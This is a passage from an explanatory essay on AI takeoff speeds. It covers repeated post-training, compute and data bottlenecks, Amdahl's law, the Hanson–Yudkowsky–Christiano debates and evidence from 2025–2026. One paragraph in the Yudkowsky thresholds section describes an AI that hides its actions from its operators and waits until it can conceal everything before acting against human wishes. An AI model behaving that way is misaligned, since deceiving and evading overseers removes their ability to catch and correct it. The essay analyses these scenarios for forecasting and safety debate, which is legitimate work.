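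Repeated post-training could have the same problem on a longer timescale. Suppose a company pretrains a new model every 12 weeks and gives it a round of post-training every two weeks. If each round made the model 1.5 times as capable, six rounds would multiply capability by about 11, and the generation time that matters would be two weeks. If the gains halved each time, from 50 percent to 25, 12.5 and so on, six rounds would multiply capability by only about 2.3, mostly in the first two. Further progress would then have to wait for the next pretrained model, so the generation time that matters would be closer to 12 weeks.

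A central question is therefore how much post-training can add before a company needs a new base model, and there is little public evidence on it. Eth and Davidson observed in March 2025 that post-training was becoming longer and more important for new abilities. Its growing importance makes it a more promising substitute for pretraining, but longer post-training also lengthens each generation. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training and more efficient training as possible workarounds, but consider it unclear how far either can go.

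### Work that has to happen in order

Even if training took no time, researchers would need the results of some experiments before they could design the next ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI illustrates this limit with the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

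The standard growth model allows for some crowding, since λ can be below 1. But it assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that lets a team of AI agents share a project is one example.

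What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard model's conclusions still hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. We can't tell from high historical estimates of r which of these outcomes to expect, because in Trammell's view the scarce input in the past was usually researchers, not ways to coordinate them.

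Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one, so this obstacle helps set the minimum generation time. The second, poor coordination, mainly reduces how much the researchers achieve in each generation, because copies of an AI may repeat one another's work or fail to learn from one another's results.

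Coordination may be easier for AI than for people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement from this. But because the copies are so similar, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the physicist who argued with Einstein about the theory.

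*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same tenfold limit on speedup for science in general as Thorstad's example. The slow tenth of the work is a chain of insights that must come one after another, however many AI agents share the routine work. This limit would keep a 24-week generation from shrinking below 2.4 weeks, which is close to the floor in Thorstad's example. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and the argument covers only the effect of adding agents. An AI that thought faster, or needed fewer attempts to find each insight, could get through the chain sooner, but the wait for an experiment to finish would be harder to shorten.

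Trammell still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion and doesn't claim that these limits will necessarily delay one. His argument mainly weakens forecasts of when one will happen. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before adding agents stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

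### Testing, and the pace in 2026

Testing can also set a floor on the length of a generation, and companies or governments can choose how high it is. If every new system in the 24-week example needed four weeks of tests before it could work on its successor, the shortest generation would take six weeks instead of two. Yearly growth at the floor would drop from about 38,000-fold to about 34-fold. To slow the loop, the tests would have to delay the company's internal use of the system, not just its public release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before internal use. Competition gives companies an incentive to avoid such delays, and AI could also make many of the tests faster.

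There is no good public record of how long generations take now. Davidson wrote in March 2025 that leading companies released new frontier models one to two years apart, though training took only about three months. Some intervals in 2026 look much shorter. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI publication on GPT-5.6 from July 2026 and the company's safety report on GPT-6 Astra from September.

This doesn't show that OpenAI's generation time has fallen to two months. The two intervals may not be comparable, because Davidson was probably counting larger steps than the one from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. Successive models can also share pretraining, and companies can work on several at once. A company with three overlapping projects could release a model every eight weeks even if each took 24 weeks to produce.

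Measuring generation time requires knowing when each system started contributing to research and when a successor built with its help took over. Companies have those dates but don't include them in release announcements. Ord suggests a rule under which companies would disclose generation times, in particular for pretraining and for post-training with checkable problems. Those disclosures would show whether the longer of the two is getting shorter.

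## Would computing power, data or tasks that resist automation hold the loop back?

Even if generations are short and the returns to research effort are high, the loop might stall at a bottleneck that more AI researchers can't remove. The main candidates are the chips that experiments need, the data that models learn from, and the research tasks that AI can't do.

### Computing power

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. Automation then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but no new chips. If researchers and chips are substitutes, the extra researchers can largely make up for the lack of new chips by planning each test more carefully, catching mistakes in the code before it runs, and finding smaller tests that answer the same question. If they are complements, adding researchers doesn't help much without adding chips, and most of the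 new researchers will be waiting for a turn on the chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to staff, the company uses 2 percent more compute per employee. If σ is 0.5, the company uses 0.5 percent more. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

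In the usual formula, with equal weight on both inputs:

research effort = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

C is compute for experiments and L is research labour, each relative to its starting level. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(C × L). With C held at 1, it gives these results:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
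| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 | none |

Any value below 1 means that a lack of chips would eventually stop research effort from growing, but the limit can be high. Research effort could rise up to sixteenfold at a value of 0.8, and more than 500-fold at 0.9.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu apply this to a fully automated loop. If σ is above 1, the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1, as in the standard growth model. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour supplies only part of the research effort. With the equal weights used here, r would have to be above 2, higher than any central estimate for AI from Ho and Whitfill or from Tadepalli. If σ is below 1, a lasting acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as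 software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

#### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on headcount, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

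When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which suggested that compute and researchers are good substitutes. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, because a small test may reveal little about a huge model. With this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

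The answer changes because the price of a calculation has fallen while the price of a frontier experiment has risen. Suppose calculations become half as expensive while the largest training runs grow tenfold. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much as before. If the company also spends a growing share of its budget on computing, it may be buying more calculations because they have become cheap and can replace some of its researchers' work. Or it may be paying more for experiments that have become expensive, because its researchers can't work without them.

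Whitfill and Wu don't choose firmly between the two versions. They have better data for raw compute, but if that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. The estimate changed drastically, which is some evidence for complements.

It is weak evidence, however, because the frontier version depends most on the least reliable numbers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. The estimate would be unaffected if the true ratio were different but constant, but it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,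 cite a very different estimate for 2024, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. They consider the question of substitution unresolved.

#### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but this removes the bottleneck only if experiments don't have to keep pace with the most advanced models. Suppose a company's research chips can handle one full-size training run a month, and algorithms become ten times as efficient. The company can now train ten models a month as good as its old best one. But it will also use the new algorithms to train a better flagship model on the same number of chips as before, and its research chips can still run only one test a month at that new level.

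The company could get around this for a while by testing ideas on models of a fixed capability. The same software progress would then multiply both its AI researchers and its experiments, so complementarity would matter much less. This works only if the lessons carry over to larger models. They may not always, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements are worth far more at large scale.

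Researchers already use small runs to predict the results of large ones. If they could learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, they could do a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether the loop can keep accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, since it is a research problem that AI could work on. They also suggest that research could shift towards methods that depend less on compute, including some that need no experiments.

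Choosing better experiments would also help, because a company that wastes fewer runs gets more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the models released in 2025. The gain is limited, because even perfect choices would leave some experiments to run.

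Past algorithms may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find if the number of chips were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, capability can't rise above 10,000, however good the algorithms become. But they add that growing compute may explain why researchers have found so many methods that work best at large scale. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than companies had, and no way to test them. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

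The compute bottleneck could therefore be strong or weak. The 49 percent figure from Tadepalli's simulations does not account for it, because the simulations include only the chips that run AI researchers and not those needed for experiments and training.

### Data

Models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the stock of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts can also provide demonstrations, but they may struggle to show a superhuman system how to do better.

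Companies therefore increasingly use synthetic data, which is generated by AI. This works best where answers are easier to check than to find. In mathematics, for example, a program can check a model's solutions, and the next model can train on the ones that pass. For tasks with many steps, developers build reinforcement learning environments, which resemble video games and let the AI practice millions of times without human help.

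Much of AI research suits this approach, since an agent can change some training code, run it, and see within hours whether the model learned faster. Biology often doesn't, because experiments have to wait for cells or patients to respond. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of self-play, with self-driving cars. Their developers also hoped for rapid cycles of practice, but the cars have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how fast they can learn on real roads.

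#### Davidson against Reed

Davidson thinks the data problem would delay AI only briefly once AI did the research. His argument rests on improving sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. A teenager learns to drive in around 20 hours, vastly less practice than Waymo's cars needed, so far more efficient learning must be possible. Automated researchers could look for such a learning method in software, where results are easy to check. If the resulting AI quickly learned law, games and drug discovery from digital material, it would probably have a general ability to learn, and a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that. Davidson also expects money to help, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

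Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, thinks the need for data would slow AI research. People learn from experience how to design experiments, judge which ideas are promising, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so even AI systems that could learn from fewer examples would lack data they need.

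Reed's example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He suspects that even if every employee wore a camera, described the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, developers would need months of recordings to begin. The first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many such delays to add up to several years. He also doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at inventing new approaches to AI, as Davidson's argument requires.

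The way companies produce training environments now gives Reed some support. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. If developers try to go too fast, he told Transformer, "you'll just produce slop."

Reed's argument is stronger for the wider economy than for the software loop. A software-driven intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research, not AI that can run TSMC, and AI companies have records of their own code, experiments and failures, as well as the experts who produced them. Research judgment is harder to learn from those records, because major choices are few and their results come late. But Davidson's argument also has a gap, because human learning shows that high sample efficiency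 is possible, not that AI researchers would find out how to achieve it in months.

Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis in which most algorithmic advances let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most supposed algorithmic progress was progress in data. If Millidge is right, future progress would depend heavily on which kinds of data work keep producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time gain, while AI could repeatedly help design new training environments.

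Progress would likely be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could pass far beyond the human range in programming, mathematics and algorithm design while its progress in medicine or management stayed slow. It might later close the gap, for example by discovering the efficient learning method that Davidson has in mind.

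### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people have to do 10 days of the work themselves. If AI does the other 90 days' work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, so it is about nine times as fast. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

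Here h is the share of the work that can't go any faster, and s is the speed-up of the rest. When h is 10 percent, the formula gives the tenfold limit in Thorstad's example and in *The Novelty Bottleneck*.

The limit on the speed-up rises as AI learns to do more of the work. If people's part of a 100-day project falls from 10 days to 5, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times, and at one day it is 100 times. Today's human share therefore doesn't set a lasting limit on the loop. There is a lasting limit only if AI never learns to do some share of the work.

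Amdahl's law also assumes that doing one task better can't make up for doing less of another, whereas a research team with mediocre ideas can partly compensate by testing many more of them. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, which makes them imperfect complements. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, with unlimited capacity, and people moved to the remaining 10 percent, research capacity in this model would be about 370 times what people could achieve alone. With perfect complements it would be 10 times, so we can infer little about the ceiling from the share of automated tasks alone. Reaching either ceiling with a fixed stock of chips would require AI to become much more efficient to run.

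#### Spurts that stall

The same problem can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that divides its computing power between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses 50 units, perfecting the one AI can improve cuts the total from 100 to 50, and then progress stops. Some improvements also have low natural limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses half of the chip's theoretical capacity, the code can get at most twice as fast.

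AI progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help first with problems where results are easy to check, such as lowering the cost of running a model, and later with harder ones, such as finding new network designs. An early acceleration might come entirely from the easier problems.

In an experiment METR published in July 2026, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train in the shortest time. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. The human programmers' early gains cost more, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is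 better evidence that such a plateau can happen than of where it lies now.

#### Lambert's objection, and what has happened since

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the Tülu 3 language models, argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that frontier research is too messy to automate quickly. He was responding in 2025 to *AI 2027*, whose projected speed-ups he considered very unlikely. He argued that AI agents are good at raising or lowering a clear number, such as a benchmark score, but that much research requires people to look through the data, develop intuitions, and sometimes commit a large training run to a hunch. He doubted that optimizing narrow measures would lead anybody to try something like GPT-3, OpenAI's first very large language model, or the reasoning models that came later.

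Lambert thought data usually mattered most, and success with it was partly luck. When his team added a small synthetic dataset meant to teach Tülu 3 to follow instructions, the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. He gave this as an example of a gain that no agent could have found by steadily improving a score. He also doubted that companies so short of compute would give automated researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. He expected people and AI to work closely together for at least a few years, with no obvious acceleration.

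Automation has since moved quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In a separate project, an automated system produced research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference. Workshop standards can be lower than those for the main program.

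Companies have also started giving automated researchers more chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have been below 1 percent at the start, so the figure doesn't show that automated researchers now use most of the chips, but it conflicts with Lambert's expectation.

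These developments weaken his argument about the pace of automation more than his argument about what is hard to automate. Approved code and supervised tasks are mostly the well-defined work that he expected AI to do well. GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. The best evidence against the rest of his case would be an AI system that chose an unfashionable research direction and turned out to be right, which the automation figures don't measure. However, METR found no clear bottleneck when it examined Anthropic's research in October 2026.

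#### When feedback can overcome the hard tasks

Even if some tasks stay hard to automate for years, progress could accelerate if enough other gains feed back into research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several connected sectors, including software and hardware. Better chips make software research more productive, and better software helps to design chips. More capable AI also raises output and income, which pay for more research.

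Such loops can sustain an acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, progress accelerates if the combined strength of the feedback is above 1. In an invented example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself. If spending AI's earnings on chips added another 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

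In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change this conclusion as long as AI took them over fast enough. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will hold research back. The six-year figure also doesn't estimate how long a hard takeoff would take, because the date of a singularity doesn't show when AI would cross the human range.

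### Which bottleneck could stop a takeoff?

Of the three constraints, a shortage of compute is the most likely to stop a hard takeoff. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs, and AI doesn't keep getting better at learning from small ones, a loop that relies on software improvements alone will stall however many researchers it has. It might still bring a large one-time speed-up before it stalls, as the ceilings for σ of 0.8 or 0.9 show.

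Tasks that resist automation would stop the loop only if AI never learned an essential part of research. If AI learned the last tasks slowly, they would mainly postpone full automation, and the loop could still be very fast afterwards. A shortage of data would probably also cause delay, and would hold back fields with slow feedback more than AI research. But Reed's several years of delay would turn a hard takeoff into a soft one, even if AI reached the same level in the end.

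More chips could restart a stalled software loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which AI and robots help produce more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent. The figures are about 65 percent for chip technology and about 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense because more chips can run both more AI researchers and more experiments.

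The loops through hardware are also slower. AI already helps engineers lay out chips, but better designs bring no gains until factories make the chips and data centers install them. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, so at that rate it would not double during a six-month takeoff. Local opposition can slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled for this reason in the first three months of 2026. If each round of progress required more chips, AI could still go far beyond the human range, but it would probably take years.

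## Would weaker self-improving systems come first and make the change gradual?

Even if no bottleneck stops the loop, it may start so weakly that people see a takeoff coming years ahead. New technologies usually arrive in poor versions first. If AI research follows this pattern, mediocre systems will speed it up a little and better ones more, so companies and governments will have time to adjust. A hard takeoff would then require a sudden jump in AI progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are extremely rare, but treats the question as open.

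### Hanson: thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008.

Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools good at improving one another. The company keeps each improvement to itself and uses it to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

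The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

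In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that even an insect's intelligence is largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. He thinks a mind good at most things would need thousands of good parts, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares expecting a single project to invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and expecting one blacksmith to make it alone and use it to rule the town.

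*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI design. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes his estimate of "much less than one percent" for a scenario in which such an AI also changes its goals radically as it grows. His estimate is low partly because the scenario needs an advance that is very lumpy, broadly useful and secret for a long time, and each of these is rare by itself. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson says he would take notice, and might change his mind, if citations in recent machine learning research were unusually concentrated on a few works, because bigger advances attract more citations.

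Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better mouse does not make its inventor smarter. He adds "recursivity" to Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull ahead. Recursivity is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

Hanson's argument is strong against the small-team scenario. In an exchange with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky says that when he debated Hanson, "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips) was not a well-known way to make progress. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about how much this matters for Yudkowsky's original theory, but an approach that needs that many chips favors rich companies over a few people with a clever idea.

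*Foom & Doom 1* defends the small-team scenario for a kind of AI that does not exist yet. It estimates that this AI would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, and concedes that language models have developed very differently. *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, but little in recent AI progress supports it.

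Even if Hanson is right, several large companies could speed up together, so his argument is weaker against a hard takeoff in general than against a takeover by one project.

### Christiano: fairly good before excellent

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that AI will speed up its own development slightly, then significantly, then radically, so fairly good systems will already have changed the world by the time excellent ones exist.

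His main reason is that developers want useful AI and will look for whatever makes it more useful. If a simple change could make a product ten times better, somebody would probably have made it already. The same applies to investment. If a company can raise money to train AI that could take over the world, it was probably worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier to train AI that could only transform the world.

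Amdahl's law supports him on research. The maximum speed-up rises as the human share of the work shrinks, so research could be many times faster before full automation, and removing the last human task need not cause a sudden change. But the law doesn't specify whether the human share takes ten years or ten weeks to fall from a tenth to a hundredth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over whether weaker self-improving systems would make the change gradual. Yudkowsky accepts that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, but perhaps only by a month or an hour. He accuses Christiano of tacitly assuming that "before" means five years.

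### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky's first reply is that a small change in a feedback loop can greatly change its results. He returns to Fermi's uranium pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a chain reaction somewhere between its 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, he had a control rod pulled out in stages. At each stage the radiation rose and then leveled off, until the last one, when it kept climbing. A slight increase in k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from just below 1 to just above it is enough to produce a runaway reaction.

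The comparison supports Christiano too. Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to k further improvements. One improvement by human researchers then produces this total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), if k is below 1

The loop multiplies the effect of human research by 2 when k is 0.5, by 10 when k is 0.9, and by 100 when k is 0.99. If k rises slowly, there will be plenty of warning before it reaches 1, much as Fermi's instruments showed the radiation leveling off higher each time, but there will be very little if one discovery takes k from 0.5 to 1.2.

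The number of generations also matters. Yudkowsky contrasts a k of 0.999 with one of 1.001:

| Generations | Size of each generation if k is 0.999 | If k is 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 times the first | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 0.37 times | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | almost nothing | about 22,000 times |

In Fermi's pile, a thousand generations took less than two minutes. If an AI generation took two weeks, a thousand would take 38 years. So AI that had only just crossed the threshold would not take off in weeks. A takeoff in weeks would require k to rise well above 1, and the dispute is about how fast k would rise.

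*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on their debate, also points out that AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, because a system keeps the improvements it has already made. The essay suggests that a more natural question is whether each breakthrough takes more or less time than the one before, which is what r measures.

Fermi could also calculate from theory which layer would make the pile's chain reaction self-sustaining. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, so the pile shows that sharp thresholds are possible, but not that AI research has one.

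Yudkowsky describes other thresholds that depend on an AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait, because its operators might catch it. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears, so its behavior changes all at once even if its ability rises smoothly. Regulation could create a similar threshold in the economy. Self-driving cars need official permission before they can add much to output, but an AI acting against human wishes would not ask for it.

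### Chimpanzees, humans and insights

Yudkowsky's favorite precedent is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans separated only a few million years ago and share about 95 percent of their genetic material, but chimpanzees have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. According to the essay on the debate, the number of neurons increased about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to science and spaceships. *Surprised by Brains* (2008) suggests several possible reasons, including a "single missing gear" that makes the difference between walking and flying.

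Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science, so a simple change that would have made them far better at technology could go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Setting one up would sharply increase its sales, but few companies that care about profit would leave such an easy gain untouched. AI companies care a great deal about how useful their systems are, so they probably wouldn't leave simple improvements unused either.

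Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the example shows. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced one that could handle a vastly wider range of problems. So such changes are possible, and AI developers might come across one.

Human evolution shows that a small design change can have a huge effect, but it is a single case, and the jump was sudden only by evolutionary standards. Christiano also gives a good reason to expect fewer such surprises when thousands of engineers are looking for them.

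Yudkowsky's other source of jumps is insight, by which he means knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He distinguishes it from a cascade, in which one invention happens to lead to another, as farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

The transformer is the nearest thing to such an insight in recent AI. It made many kinds of language tasks easier at once, and Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch to it with much of the progress in training efficiency. But Google's researchers published the design in 2017, other companies adopted it, and its advantage grew along with their computing power over several years. So a big insight can produce a fairly steady rise if its full benefit depends on having more chips. The rise from the same discovery might look much more abrupt if compute were fixed, or if AI systems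 could apply the insight everywhere within days.

Yudkowsky also cited Bitcoin, the first airplane and AlphaGo as historical examples, while Christiano cited ships, computers and chess programs. Christiano explained AlphaGo by noting that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. With trillions of dollars going into AI, he expected competitors to fill most such gaps. His argument is plausible, but selected examples can support almost any conclusion.

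### A steep climb without a jump

Progress can also be smooth and still leave people very little time, and this gap in the objection doesn't depend on thresholds or insights.

The essay on the debate describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. People care only about the second year, though the rate of improvement is the same in both. On the invented scale used earlier, the accelerating loop goes through every level from human to beyond anyone's understanding in about six and a half months.

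Tom Davidson's 2023 model reaches a similar result with more realistic inputs. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all human jobs would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, measured by economic value. He considered values around 10,000 times the most likely.

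In Davidson's model, effective compute would grow roughly tenfold a year without feedback, so a 10,000-fold gap would take about four years to close. But impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for more chips, and AI gradually takes over research tasks, which speeds up the search for better algorithms and hardware. With this feedback, the central forecast was about three years. Davidson then expected AI to go from matching professionals at nearly all intellectual work to far surpassing them within another 1 to 12 months.

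Some of the model's dates now look much too late. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, and that AI would be able to do a large part of AI and chip research around 2040. But the model's conclusion about how progress speeds up doesn't depend on those dates. Davidson is on the gradualist side of the debate, and the model contains no sudden discovery, yet it still ends in what could be a hard takeoff.

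Christiano expects the change to be obvious well before AI becomes uncontrollable, but he also expects the whole process to take only a few years and the world to change very quickly throughout. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how much warning people get before the fastest part begins.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI's role in research has so far grown much as Christiano expected. Coding assistants were helping AI researchers a little in 2021. At Anthropic, AI went from writing little of the approved code in early 2025 to writing most of it by May 2026, and by October 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's progress about 1.9-fold. Mediocre help with AI research therefore came years before great help. Yudkowsky could still answer that none of these systems has the kind of general ability he means.

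But the later steps have been quick. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with little supervision rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in five months. The rise was gradual in that the share passed through the values in between, but a government that needed a year to respond could not have done so before it reached a quarter.

*Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools have changed research jobs abruptly but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. Neither side can settle whether it will from the early months alone, because a self-improvement loop that will fade can initially look much like one that will explode.

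Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question to bet on, which was whether AI would achieve an early win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. By July 2026 two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Success at the contest shows that progress was fast, but it doesn't show whether that progress was smooth or came in a sudden jump.

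#### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The best candidate for a jump came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations. Anthropic had tracked its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores had followed a straight line for some time, and Mythos Preview was well above it. Anthropic estimated the change in two ways, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the faster trend:

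| Start of the faster trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

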